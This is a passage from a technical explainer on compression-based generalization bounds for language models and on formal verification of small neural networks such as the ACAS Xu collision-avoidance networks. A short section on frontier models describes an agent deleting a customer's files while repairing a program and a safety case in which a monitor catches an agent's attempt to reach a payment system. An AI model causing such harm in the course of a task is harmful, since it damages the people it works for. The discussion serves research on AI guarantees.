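Compressing an ordinary GPT-2 after training leaves it far larger than 8 kilobytes, so Lotfi and colleagues changed the training. Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights generated from a fixed seed, which add nothing to the compressed size, and records only how training changes them. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but at rank 4 the two thin matrices have only 6,144 between them. SubLoRA then uses a fixed random projection to compute all the thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers, and training adjusts only that list. Near the end of training, quantisation restricts the numbers to a few permitted values, and a standard code compresses the result.

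| Version of GPT-2 small | Bound (bits per token) | Measured on new text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training, compressed afterwards | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| *Random guessing* | 15.62 | |

A loss of 12.12 bits means giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 4,450. The SubLoRA model actually achieves 1 in 1,480, and the ordinary GPT-2 achieves 1 in 20. The model with the guarantee is far worse than the one people would use, and its output is mostly a jumble of common words. Still, the bound proves that the network learned something about English that carries over to new documents.

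Lotfi and colleagues also conclude that larger models get better bounds, but the evidence is thin. Their four larger models, with 354 to 849 million weights, have bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. These are at most 0.17 bits better than the small model's bound, and they do not fall steadily with size. The team tried far fewer settings for the larger models, which may have hidden a stronger trend.

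### From documents to tokens

Eight million documents is a small sample compared with 9 billion tokens. A second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, uses tokens as examples without assuming that they are independent.

At each position, we can compare the actual loss with its expected value given the text so far, averaged over every possible next token. The difference has an expected value of zero whatever came before, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. A gambler's winnings at fair games are also a martingale, even if he sets each stake based on his earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits how far the total can stray from zero, and for differences of limited range it gives the same formula as Hoeffding's inequality. The Occam bound therefore keeps its form, with m now the number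 of tokens. For OpenWebText, this allows a model description about a thousand times longer.

Eight megabytes is enough for a language model that works. GPT-2 small, trained in the ordinary way and then quantised, gets a bound of 7.61 bits and writes readable English. Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for public versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with about 2 bits per weight, using Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound is 4.28 bits for the model with 7 billion weights. For the model with 70 billion, one table in the paper gives 6.14 bits and another gives 6.39. Random guessing scores 14.97 bits with LLaMA2's vocabulary, which is smaller than GPT-2's, so all these bounds are informative.

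The measured training losses of these models are roughly 2.6 to 3 bits per token. The rest of the bound comes mostly from the length of the model's description. Seventy billion weights at 2 bits each take 140 billion bits, which makes the square root in the Occam bound 0.20. Multiplying this by a loss range of about 18 bits adds 3.6 bits per token to the bound. For the 7-billion-weight version, the same term is 1.2 bits. The larger model fits the data better, but its bound is worse because it has ten times as many weights for the same number of tokens.

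Because the formula includes a penalty for every bit of the model, it holds no matter how Meta chose those bits or how much of Amber, if any, LLaMA2 was trained on.

### The fixed contexts

The token bound has the serious limitation that it applies only to contexts already in the sample. It limits the expected loss when the next token after each context is drawn again and the contexts stay the same. If a training document is a recipe that begins "Melt the butter in a", the bound covers "pan", "saucepan" and whatever else could have followed those words in that document, but not a new recipe or a question that a user types tomorrow. The document bound covers new documents, so the two figures for GPT-2, 12.12 and 7.61 bits, are limits on different quantities.

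Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the quantity is still meaningful, because many continuations are possible after most contexts, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by memorising the ones it saw. They also estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found correlations of 98 and 99 per cent with average accuracy and average perplexity (another measure of prediction error) on other language tasks. However, GPT-2 comes in only four sizes, and any two measures that improve steadily with size would correlate strongly.

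A comparison with much simpler models is more convincing. A Markov chain that predicts each token from the one before it is little more than a table of token pairs, and its best token bound on OpenWebText is 10.5 bits. Longer chains have worse bounds because they have to store too many combinations. SubLoRA's bound is 10.49 bits, about the same as the token-pair table's. The quantised GPT-2's bound is much lower, at 7.61 bits.

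For some uses, we want fixed contexts. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and change a few of its amino acids. A model of antibody sequences with 94 million weights got a bound of 1.62 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

LLaMA2's bound worsens as the model grows because the number of training tokens stays the same. Developers with more computing power usually increase both model size and the number of tokens. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, imply that the best use of a fixed computing budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the token bound changes as models grow at this ratio.

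Let C be the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term for δ. At b bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, C is about b·ln 2/20. Azuma's inequality then gives a bound on the generalization gap that is proportional to √C and is the same for a model with a hundred million parameters as for one with a hundred billion.

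Finzi and colleagues replace it with a new martingale inequality that takes account of how much the loss varies:

gap ≤ Δ·C + Σ·√C.

To calculate Σ, we compare the actual loss at each position with the loss we would expect if the next token were drawn from the model's probabilities. Σ is small if the two are usually close. Earlier inequalities of this type required the true variance, which nobody knows for text, but Σ can be calculated from the model and its training data alone. C is well below 1, so replacing √C with C in the main term makes that term much smaller.

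With smoothing and quantisation included, the full bound for the smoothed, quantised model is

risk ≤ training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (loss added by quantisation).

For a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per parameter, the paper's rounded figures for the four added terms are 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats per token, or about 1.8 in total. Adding this to a typical training loss of about 2 nats gives a proven limit of about 3.8 nats, nearly twice the training loss. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats.

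Finzi and colleagues tested whether the bound tightens with scale on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public, quantised to 4 bits per parameter. The bound falls as the models grow, but the two largest added terms, C·ln V and √(2C), depend only on the ratio of parameters to tokens and together stay at about 2 nats. Their fitted curve for Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion, which lowers the bound by only 0.16 nats. Quantisation also degrades larger models slightly less. Most of the improvement comes from the lower training loss, and the guaranteed gap shrinks only a little.

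The paper's second argument is more promising. In it, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of text with the model, both train on it, and they repeat this for the rest of the dataset. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained model, and the length of the message is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the trained model gives an estimate of the information in the weights. Loss falls steeply at first and then flattens, so this estimate grows only about as fast as the square root of model size, and C shrinks toward zero.

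This would make the gap vanish for large enough models. But one of the two quantities in the subtraction is an estimate, and a proof would need a strict limit, so the result is strong evidence about the information in the weights but not a guarantee. The method also gives worse figures than counting bits for all the Pythia models. Finzi and colleagues expect it to give better ones somewhere above 20 billion parameters, if the scaling laws continue to hold.

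### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

After learning to predict text, many models are then trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves a lower limit on how often the resulting model will succeed on new tasks.

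These bounds take the original model as given and count only the bits needed to describe the update, meaning the change that reinforcement learning makes to the weights. That takes far fewer bits than describing the whole model. Unlike in next-token prediction, the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, because it draws each token at random.

They generate this randomness in advance to separate it from the model. A Gumbel random number is −ln(−ln U), where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If we add an independent Gumbel number to the logarithm of each token's probability and choose the token with the highest total, we choose each token with exactly its original probability. The answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update h, and the noise comes from the same distribution for every model, so the usual inequalities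 apply.

Suppose there are m i.i.d. prompts and n answers to each, and an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update h satisfies

accuracy on new prompts ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n)·√( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ),

where C is now the length of the update in bits. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, once for the luck of the prompts and once for the luck of the noise, and divides δ among the updates as in the Occam bound.

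For example, with 10,000 prompts, an update of 100 bits, δ = 0.05 and enough answers per prompt to make 1/√n negligible, the three terms under the root are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7. Dividing their sum by 20,000 gives 0.0041, and the square root of that, 0.064, is the penalty. A model that solves 70 per cent of its training prompts is therefore guaranteed to solve at least 63.6 per cent of new ones. If the update were 14,796 times as long, the penalty would be 716 percentage points and the bound would guarantee nothing.

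That factor is the average compression Zhu and colleagues achieved. They first train a teacher with ordinary LoRA, using reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and then train a student to imitate it by distillation. The student writes answers, and the teacher's probabilities give feedback on every token, whereas the checking program gives only one result at the end. The student can change only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, and quantisation limits each number to five possible values. The teacher can be any size because the bound holds for every update at once.

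The final updates take 3,426 to 7,987 bits, which is at most a kilobyte. The penalties below follow from the theorem with 64 answers per prompt. They include 2.2 points for measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of on all the prompts.

| Tasks | Prompts | Update in bits | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
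| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Zhu and colleagues report guarantees within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. These bounds are remarkably tight compared with earlier ones for language models, and the students are useful, keeping 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. Some of the improvement over the original model may be superficial, though. The original gets only about 4 per cent of the database queries right, and the checker rejects any answer without the required markers, so part of the kilobyte may encode the answer format.

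As with the digit classifier, an ordinary test would give a better guarantee. Each training run took 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics problems, and the rest could have served as a test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing on 4,096 problems not used in training or selection would give a guarantee within 1.9 points of measured accuracy, and that guarantee could apply to the more accurate teacher. Zhu and colleagues make the same point when they extend their theorem to new domains, where labelled prompts from the domain remove the compression penalty.

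Because the theorem takes the original model as given, it also requires the prompts to be independent of that model. Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, and some of the benchmark questions in the general-knowledge set had been public for years, so its developers may well have trained on them. An ordinary test with these questions would have the same flaw. The LLaMA2 bound avoids it because its complexity term covers the whole model.

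### Sparse features and prompts

Other researchers have tried to base the bound on something smaller than the weights. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If the dictionary has m features and the model needs only P of them, there are at most (em/P)^P ways to choose them, where e ≈ 2.718. The complexity in the bound is the logarithm of that number, P·ln(em/P), which does not depend on the number of weights.

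It drops out because of an added assumption that both the language model and the autoencoder are frozen before anyone draws the certifying data. One fixed pool of P features must also suffice for nearly all inputs, and the bound must include the loss added by replacing the model's activity with the autoencoder's version. The examples are pieces of text drawn at random from a fixed dataset, which makes the draws independent. But as Lotfi and colleagues pointed out about a similar construction, the guarantee then applies to the rest of that dataset, not to new text from the same source.

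If the model is frozen and there is fresh data, one can use a test-set bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that it would be tighter than their bound, which they defend as an explanation. With 50,000 sequences and a loss range of 19 bits, Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of 0.1 bits, while an Occam bound over pools of 10,000 features from a dictionary of 25,000 allows about 8 bits. They also find that random input activates unusually many features. This might be useful for monitoring, but it's an experimental result and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

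Bounds based on the description length of a prompt are tighter. In 2023, Victor Akinwande, Yiding Jiang, Dylan Sam and Zico Kolter studied classifiers made by writing short text prompts for a frozen model that matches pictures with descriptions. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most 216 nats to describe, which adds 10.5 percentage points to the error bound with 10,000 labelled pictures. If a language model supplies the prior and the prompt is ordinary English at about 4 bits per token, it adds only 5.4 points. Their bounds for ImageNet were often within a few points of the test error. The bounds again assume that the frozen model and the prior do not depend on the pictures used to compute them, which is hard to check when a model has trained on much of the public internet.

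### A lower bound on false answers

These results are all upper bounds on error. In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proved a lower bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They showed that a model that has learned to imitate its training text must produce false statements at some minimum rate, which depends on how hard it is to recognise valid ones.

Divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose that the training text contains only valid ones. Now consider a recognition test. Half of its items come from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The language model can take the test by calling an item valid if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If it misjudges a share r of the items, then

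rate of generated errors ≥ 2r − |V|/|E| − κ.

The last term, κ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates an output above the threshold and how often the training distribution does.

The proof bounds the two parts of 2r, which are the share of training text below the threshold and the share of errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of errors above it is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of training text below the threshold differs by at most κ from the probability that the model generates an output below it. Such an output is either an error or a valid statement, and the valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding the two bounds gives 2r ≤ error rate + |V|/|E| + κ.

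A question about somebody's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 15 per cent of the items when separating right dates from wrong ones, nearly 30 per cent of the dates it generates must be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that for such arbitrary facts, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, we should expect at least about a fifth of the answers to be wrong.

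A model can avoid false answers without contradicting the theorem. If it replies "I don't know" to every question, it makes no errors, but it is poorly calibrated to its training text, so κ is large. Later training can push a model toward admitting ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does the opposite, because most benchmarks give no credit for such answers. The lower bound is also compatible with the upper bounds above, since a model can have a low loss per token and still get many dates wrong.

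### Frontier models, tools and harmful actions

None of these bounds covers a frontier model as people use it. The token bounds apply to smoothed and quantised versions of open models, and the reinforcement learning bound applies to a tiny update to a model with 4 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues note that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger, and that nobody has shown that an update can be small enough at that scale without losing accuracy. Outsiders can't calculate these bounds for models whose weights and training data are secret.

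The theorem covers a model that uses tools over several steps if its environment always responds to the same action in the same way, as a database for test queries does. It also covers random responses that can be written as a fixed function of independent noise. It does not cover the distribution shift that occurs when live services change between training and use, and many agents work with such services.

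Guarantees against harmful actions are even further away. The reward in these theorems is 1 for a correct final answer, so an agent that repairs a program but deletes a customer's files along the way counts as a success. A developer could apply the same formula to a reward for causing no harm, but would need a program that recognises harm reliably. A penalty of 6 points would also be far too large, since a guarantee of no harm in 94 per cent of tasks would not justify giving an agent access to a bank account. The bound would describe an average over ordinary prompts, so it would offer little protection against someone who searches for the most harmful prompt.

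OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 instead uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. The main claim rests on narrower ones, for example that the agent cannot reach the payment system and that a monitor would catch an attempt. Tests, design documents or proofs support each of these. A safety case can cover tools, monitoring and misuse, which none of the theorems above do. But it provides no δ, and it can fail because its writers overlooked a danger. An error bound could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether next month's prompts will resemble the certified ones.

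### The terms of a compression bound for language models

A compression bound limits average loss per token, or average failure on tasks that a program can check, for a smoothed, quantised or lightly updated model. The document bound assumes i.i.d. documents, the token bound keeps the contexts fixed, and the bound for reinforcement learning assumes i.i.d. prompts that are independent of the original model. If a quantised model already exists, calculating a bound requires only modest computing. For the token bounds, each training run for a compressible GPT-2 took five days on four graphics processors, while calculating a bound took one to eight hours on one. Anyone with the compressed model, the encoding method and the data can repeat the calculation, so in practice outsiders can check only open models.

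## A collision-avoidance network for aircraft: proofs over sets of inputs

A low average error rate is not enough when a single wrong answer can cause a crash. Formal verification can rule out a failure for every input in a stated set, if someone can define that failure exactly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for prototype networks that tell an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. These networks have only about 13,000 parameters each, and researchers have used them to test verification tools ever since.

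### Forty-five small networks

The system, ACAS Xu, gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, meaning the aircraft can keep its course, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics. Its developers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

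There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
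- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The inputs pass through six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Engineers had earlier tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if a network passed all of them, the 3/n rule would only limit its failure rate to two in a million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted to exclude certain failures altogether, so they wrote ten properties and tried to prove them. The third is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft, the network never advises clear of conflict. In symbols, for every input with

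1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the score for clear of conflict is higher than the lowest of the other four scores. The angles are in radians, so a ψ close to 3.14 means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex is a program that searches for a counterexample, in this case an input within these limits for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

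Most of the conditions on a counterexample are linear, including the limits on the inputs, the equation for each neuron's weighted sum, and the requirement that one score be no higher than each of the others. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can usually determine quickly whether a set of linear conditions has a solution.

The ReLUs are not linear, but each one has two linear cases. Either the weighted sum is at least zero and the neuron passes it on (the active case), or the sum is at most zero and the neuron outputs zero (the inactive case). Once we choose a case for every ReLU, the simplex method can check whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no computer could go through them all.

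Reluplex puts off these choices by temporarily letting a ReLU's output be wrong for its input and then repairing it. It splits the problem into the two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also tracks the range of values each neuron can take. If a neuron's weighted sum can no longer be negative, its ReLU must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

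Reluplex proved the third property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours altogether, with an average of about 1,240 splits per network. The first property, about a distant and much slower intruder, was harder. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, at an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

### Why no method is fast for every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

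Katz and colleagues prove this by turning a known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find values that make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU is enough to compute

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

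This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum of these values over all n clauses, so it reaches n only if every clause is true. (A few more neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) An algorithm that could quickly determine, for any ReLU network, whether it can reach a given output would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The theorem is about the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks are clearly much easier to verify than the worst case. But it means that progress in verification has to come from exploiting features of the networks people want to verify.

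### Bound propagation

The best verification tools now calculate limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, through to the output. Suppose we want to prove that a tiny network computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest way is to track a range for each neuron. The two ReLUs each output a value between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is true but doesn't prove the property, because it doesn't account for how the ReLUs are related: they can't both be large.

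Linear bounds keep that information. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel and leave 1, which proves the property without any split.

In larger networks, the limits computed from the lines are usually somewhat loose. If the limit on the output is too loose for a proof, the tool divides the problem, either by cutting an input's range in two or by treating a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately. The limits are tighter in each part, and the tool keeps dividing only the parts it has not yet proved. This method is called branch and bound. A graphics processor can work on many parts at once, which is a large advantage over the original Reluplex.

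### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool solves a problem by either proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six groups of problems.

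| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Proven | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | up to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | up to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
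| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within 116 seconds each, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. VGGNet16 has more parameters than the smallest GPT-2, so the number of parameters alone does not make a network impossible to verify. The size of the input set also matters. For example, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems about a camera in a room, but some of the camera movements in those problems are only a hundredth of a millimetre long.

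Some developers train networks specifically to make proofs easier, which lowers their accuracy. One such network for CIFAR-10 labels 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly, about 15 points below the best ordinary network in the 2019 replication study. For 66.0 per cent of pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that this network's label is right and stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps has an accuracy of 57.2 per cent, and 35.5 per cent of pictures have a proof for changes of that size.

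Verification tools have bugs too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One new tool gave 955 such answers, largely because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one, in a group of problems that its own team had designed to expose unsound tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its makers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

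Rounding is another difficulty, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while computers run networks with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues had already warned that Reluplex did not guarantee soundness because it also rounds. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the edge of a property can still be a valid counterexample when one program runs the network and an invalid one when another does.

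### Randomised smoothing

In 2019, none of these methods could handle a network for full-size ImageNet pictures. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that could, because it uses only the network's outputs. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary network f on them, and returns the class that f chooses most often. This procedure is a new classifier, g, with a guarantee that f lacks.

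The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every input value. Suppose f returns class A for noisy copies of a picture x with probability p, which is more than a half. Then g returns A for every picture whose distance from x is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof has four steps:

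1. Suppose an attacker changes x by an amount δ of length d. We need to show that f still returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.
2. We know nothing about f except p, so we look for the worst f that is consistent with p. It should make its mistakes where noisy copies of x + δ are most common compared with noisy copies of x, which is far out in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore returns A up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and another class beyond it.
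3. Along the direction of δ, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. For f to return A with probability p around x, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x.
4. Seen from x + δ, the boundary is closer by d. The probability of A is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is more than a half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Since the f in step 2 could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. (If an upper limit p₂ on the probability of the second most likely class is also known, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹(p) and Φ⁻¹(p₂).)

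For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and p is at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, the radius is 1.16. At a distance of 1.0, f returns A for at least 63 per cent of noisy copies, and at 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent.

Sampling gives an estimate of p, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. If 299 noisy copies all get the label A, p is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as the 3/n rule. The draws are independent because a program generates the noise.

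Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

By 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised the figure for a radius of 0.5 to 71 per cent by using one pretrained network to remove the noise and another to classify the result.

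These radii are small. With input values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to turn one value from black to white, or to change a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, and a change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than one step. Moving the camera slightly might change the values by an average of 5 per cent of their range, a distance of at least 19. The guarantee is relevant to an attacker who makes tiny changes to a digital file, but it doesn't cover most differences between two photographs of the same object.

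### Bounds on the distribution of outputs

A proof over a set treats every input in it alike, however unlikely. But engineers often know something about how likely the inputs are. They may know the distribution of a sensor's errors, for instance, and want to know how likely a dangerous output is.

Andrey Kofnov, Daniel Kapla, Efstathia Bura and Ezio Bartocci at TU Wien presented a method in 2025 for bounding the probability that a neural network's output is dangerous. It divides the possible inputs into small regions and works out which outputs the network can produce in each. Suppose an input has a 97 per cent chance of falling in regions where the output is certain to stay below a danger level, a 2 per cent chance of falling in regions where it is certain to exceed that level, and a 1 per cent chance of falling in regions where it could do either. The probability of a dangerous output is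 then between 2 and 3 per cent, and using smaller regions would narrow the range.

The result is a bound on a probability, like an error bound, but somebody has to supply the distribution of the inputs instead of a sample. This is reasonable for the errors of a well-studied sensor, but not for photographs. The number of regions also grows very quickly with the size of the network. Kapla says that "an AI like ChatGPT is much too complex for this method" and that they have shown it to work for small networks.

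### Who writes the property

The third ACAS Xu property requires the network to react to a head-on encounter, but only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, and a strong turn moves an aircraft little more than 20 feet to the side in that time. A network that gave its first warning at this distance would satisfy the property but not prevent the collision.

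The second property turned out to be too strict. It requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks, but the team later learned that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to the eighth property revealed a mistake in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table and needed retraining. Reluplex does not determine whether the property or the network is wrong, so a person who knows the system has to examine the counterexample and decide.

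The proof also covers only the numbers that reach the network. If the intruder is 1,700 feet away but a faulty sensor reports 1,900, the input is outside the set and the third property doesn't apply. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advisories avoids collisions. That requires a model of how the aircraft move, and such proofs exist for simple systems. The 2026 competition had twelve problems in which the network to be verified included the equations of motion of the machine it controls, and three tools solved them all. The guarantee then depends on the machine moving as the equations predict.

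ACAS Xu is a favourable case because its inputs are five physical quantities and an engineer can describe a dangerous situation with a few inequalities. Language is much harder. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise, for example, when a user wants to know whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers rephrase the sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and try to prove the property that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and another rephrasing may fall outside it. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs. Even so, 61 per cent of these properties were false.

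### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on rules for machine learning since it published a roadmap in 2020. Its main guidance so far is a concept paper first published in December 2021. The paper adapts the usual way of certifying aircraft software, in which engineers write requirements at each level of the design and then verify each one. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added steps for managing the data, training the model, verifying the trained model, and verifying it again in the form that will run on the aircraft.

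One of the concept paper's objectives is that applicants provide quantifiable bounds on how well their model generalises. EASA is therefore asking for an error bound, unlike the regulators behind the EU AI Act. It is unclear whether any applicant has met the objective. One task in EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023), a research project on how to approve machine learning, was to develop ways of "obtaining quantifiable guarantees" of generalisation. EASA acknowledges that several parts of its guidance need further research before applicants have efficient and practicable ways to comply.

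An applicant could offer an ordinary test-set bound, which is quantifiable but far too weak for the most critical functions. For failures that would destroy a large aeroplane, the usual target is at most one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by the 3/n rule would require three billion hours without a failure. Formal verification needs no sample, so it could in principle support much stronger claims, but only about failures that somebody has specified. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, so it would be sensible for a regulator to ask for both.

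In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation, which are detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA (2026) has also opened a third version of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. This version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. That makes the specification problem more pressing, since there may be no pilot to notice a foolish advisory.

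### The terms of a verified property

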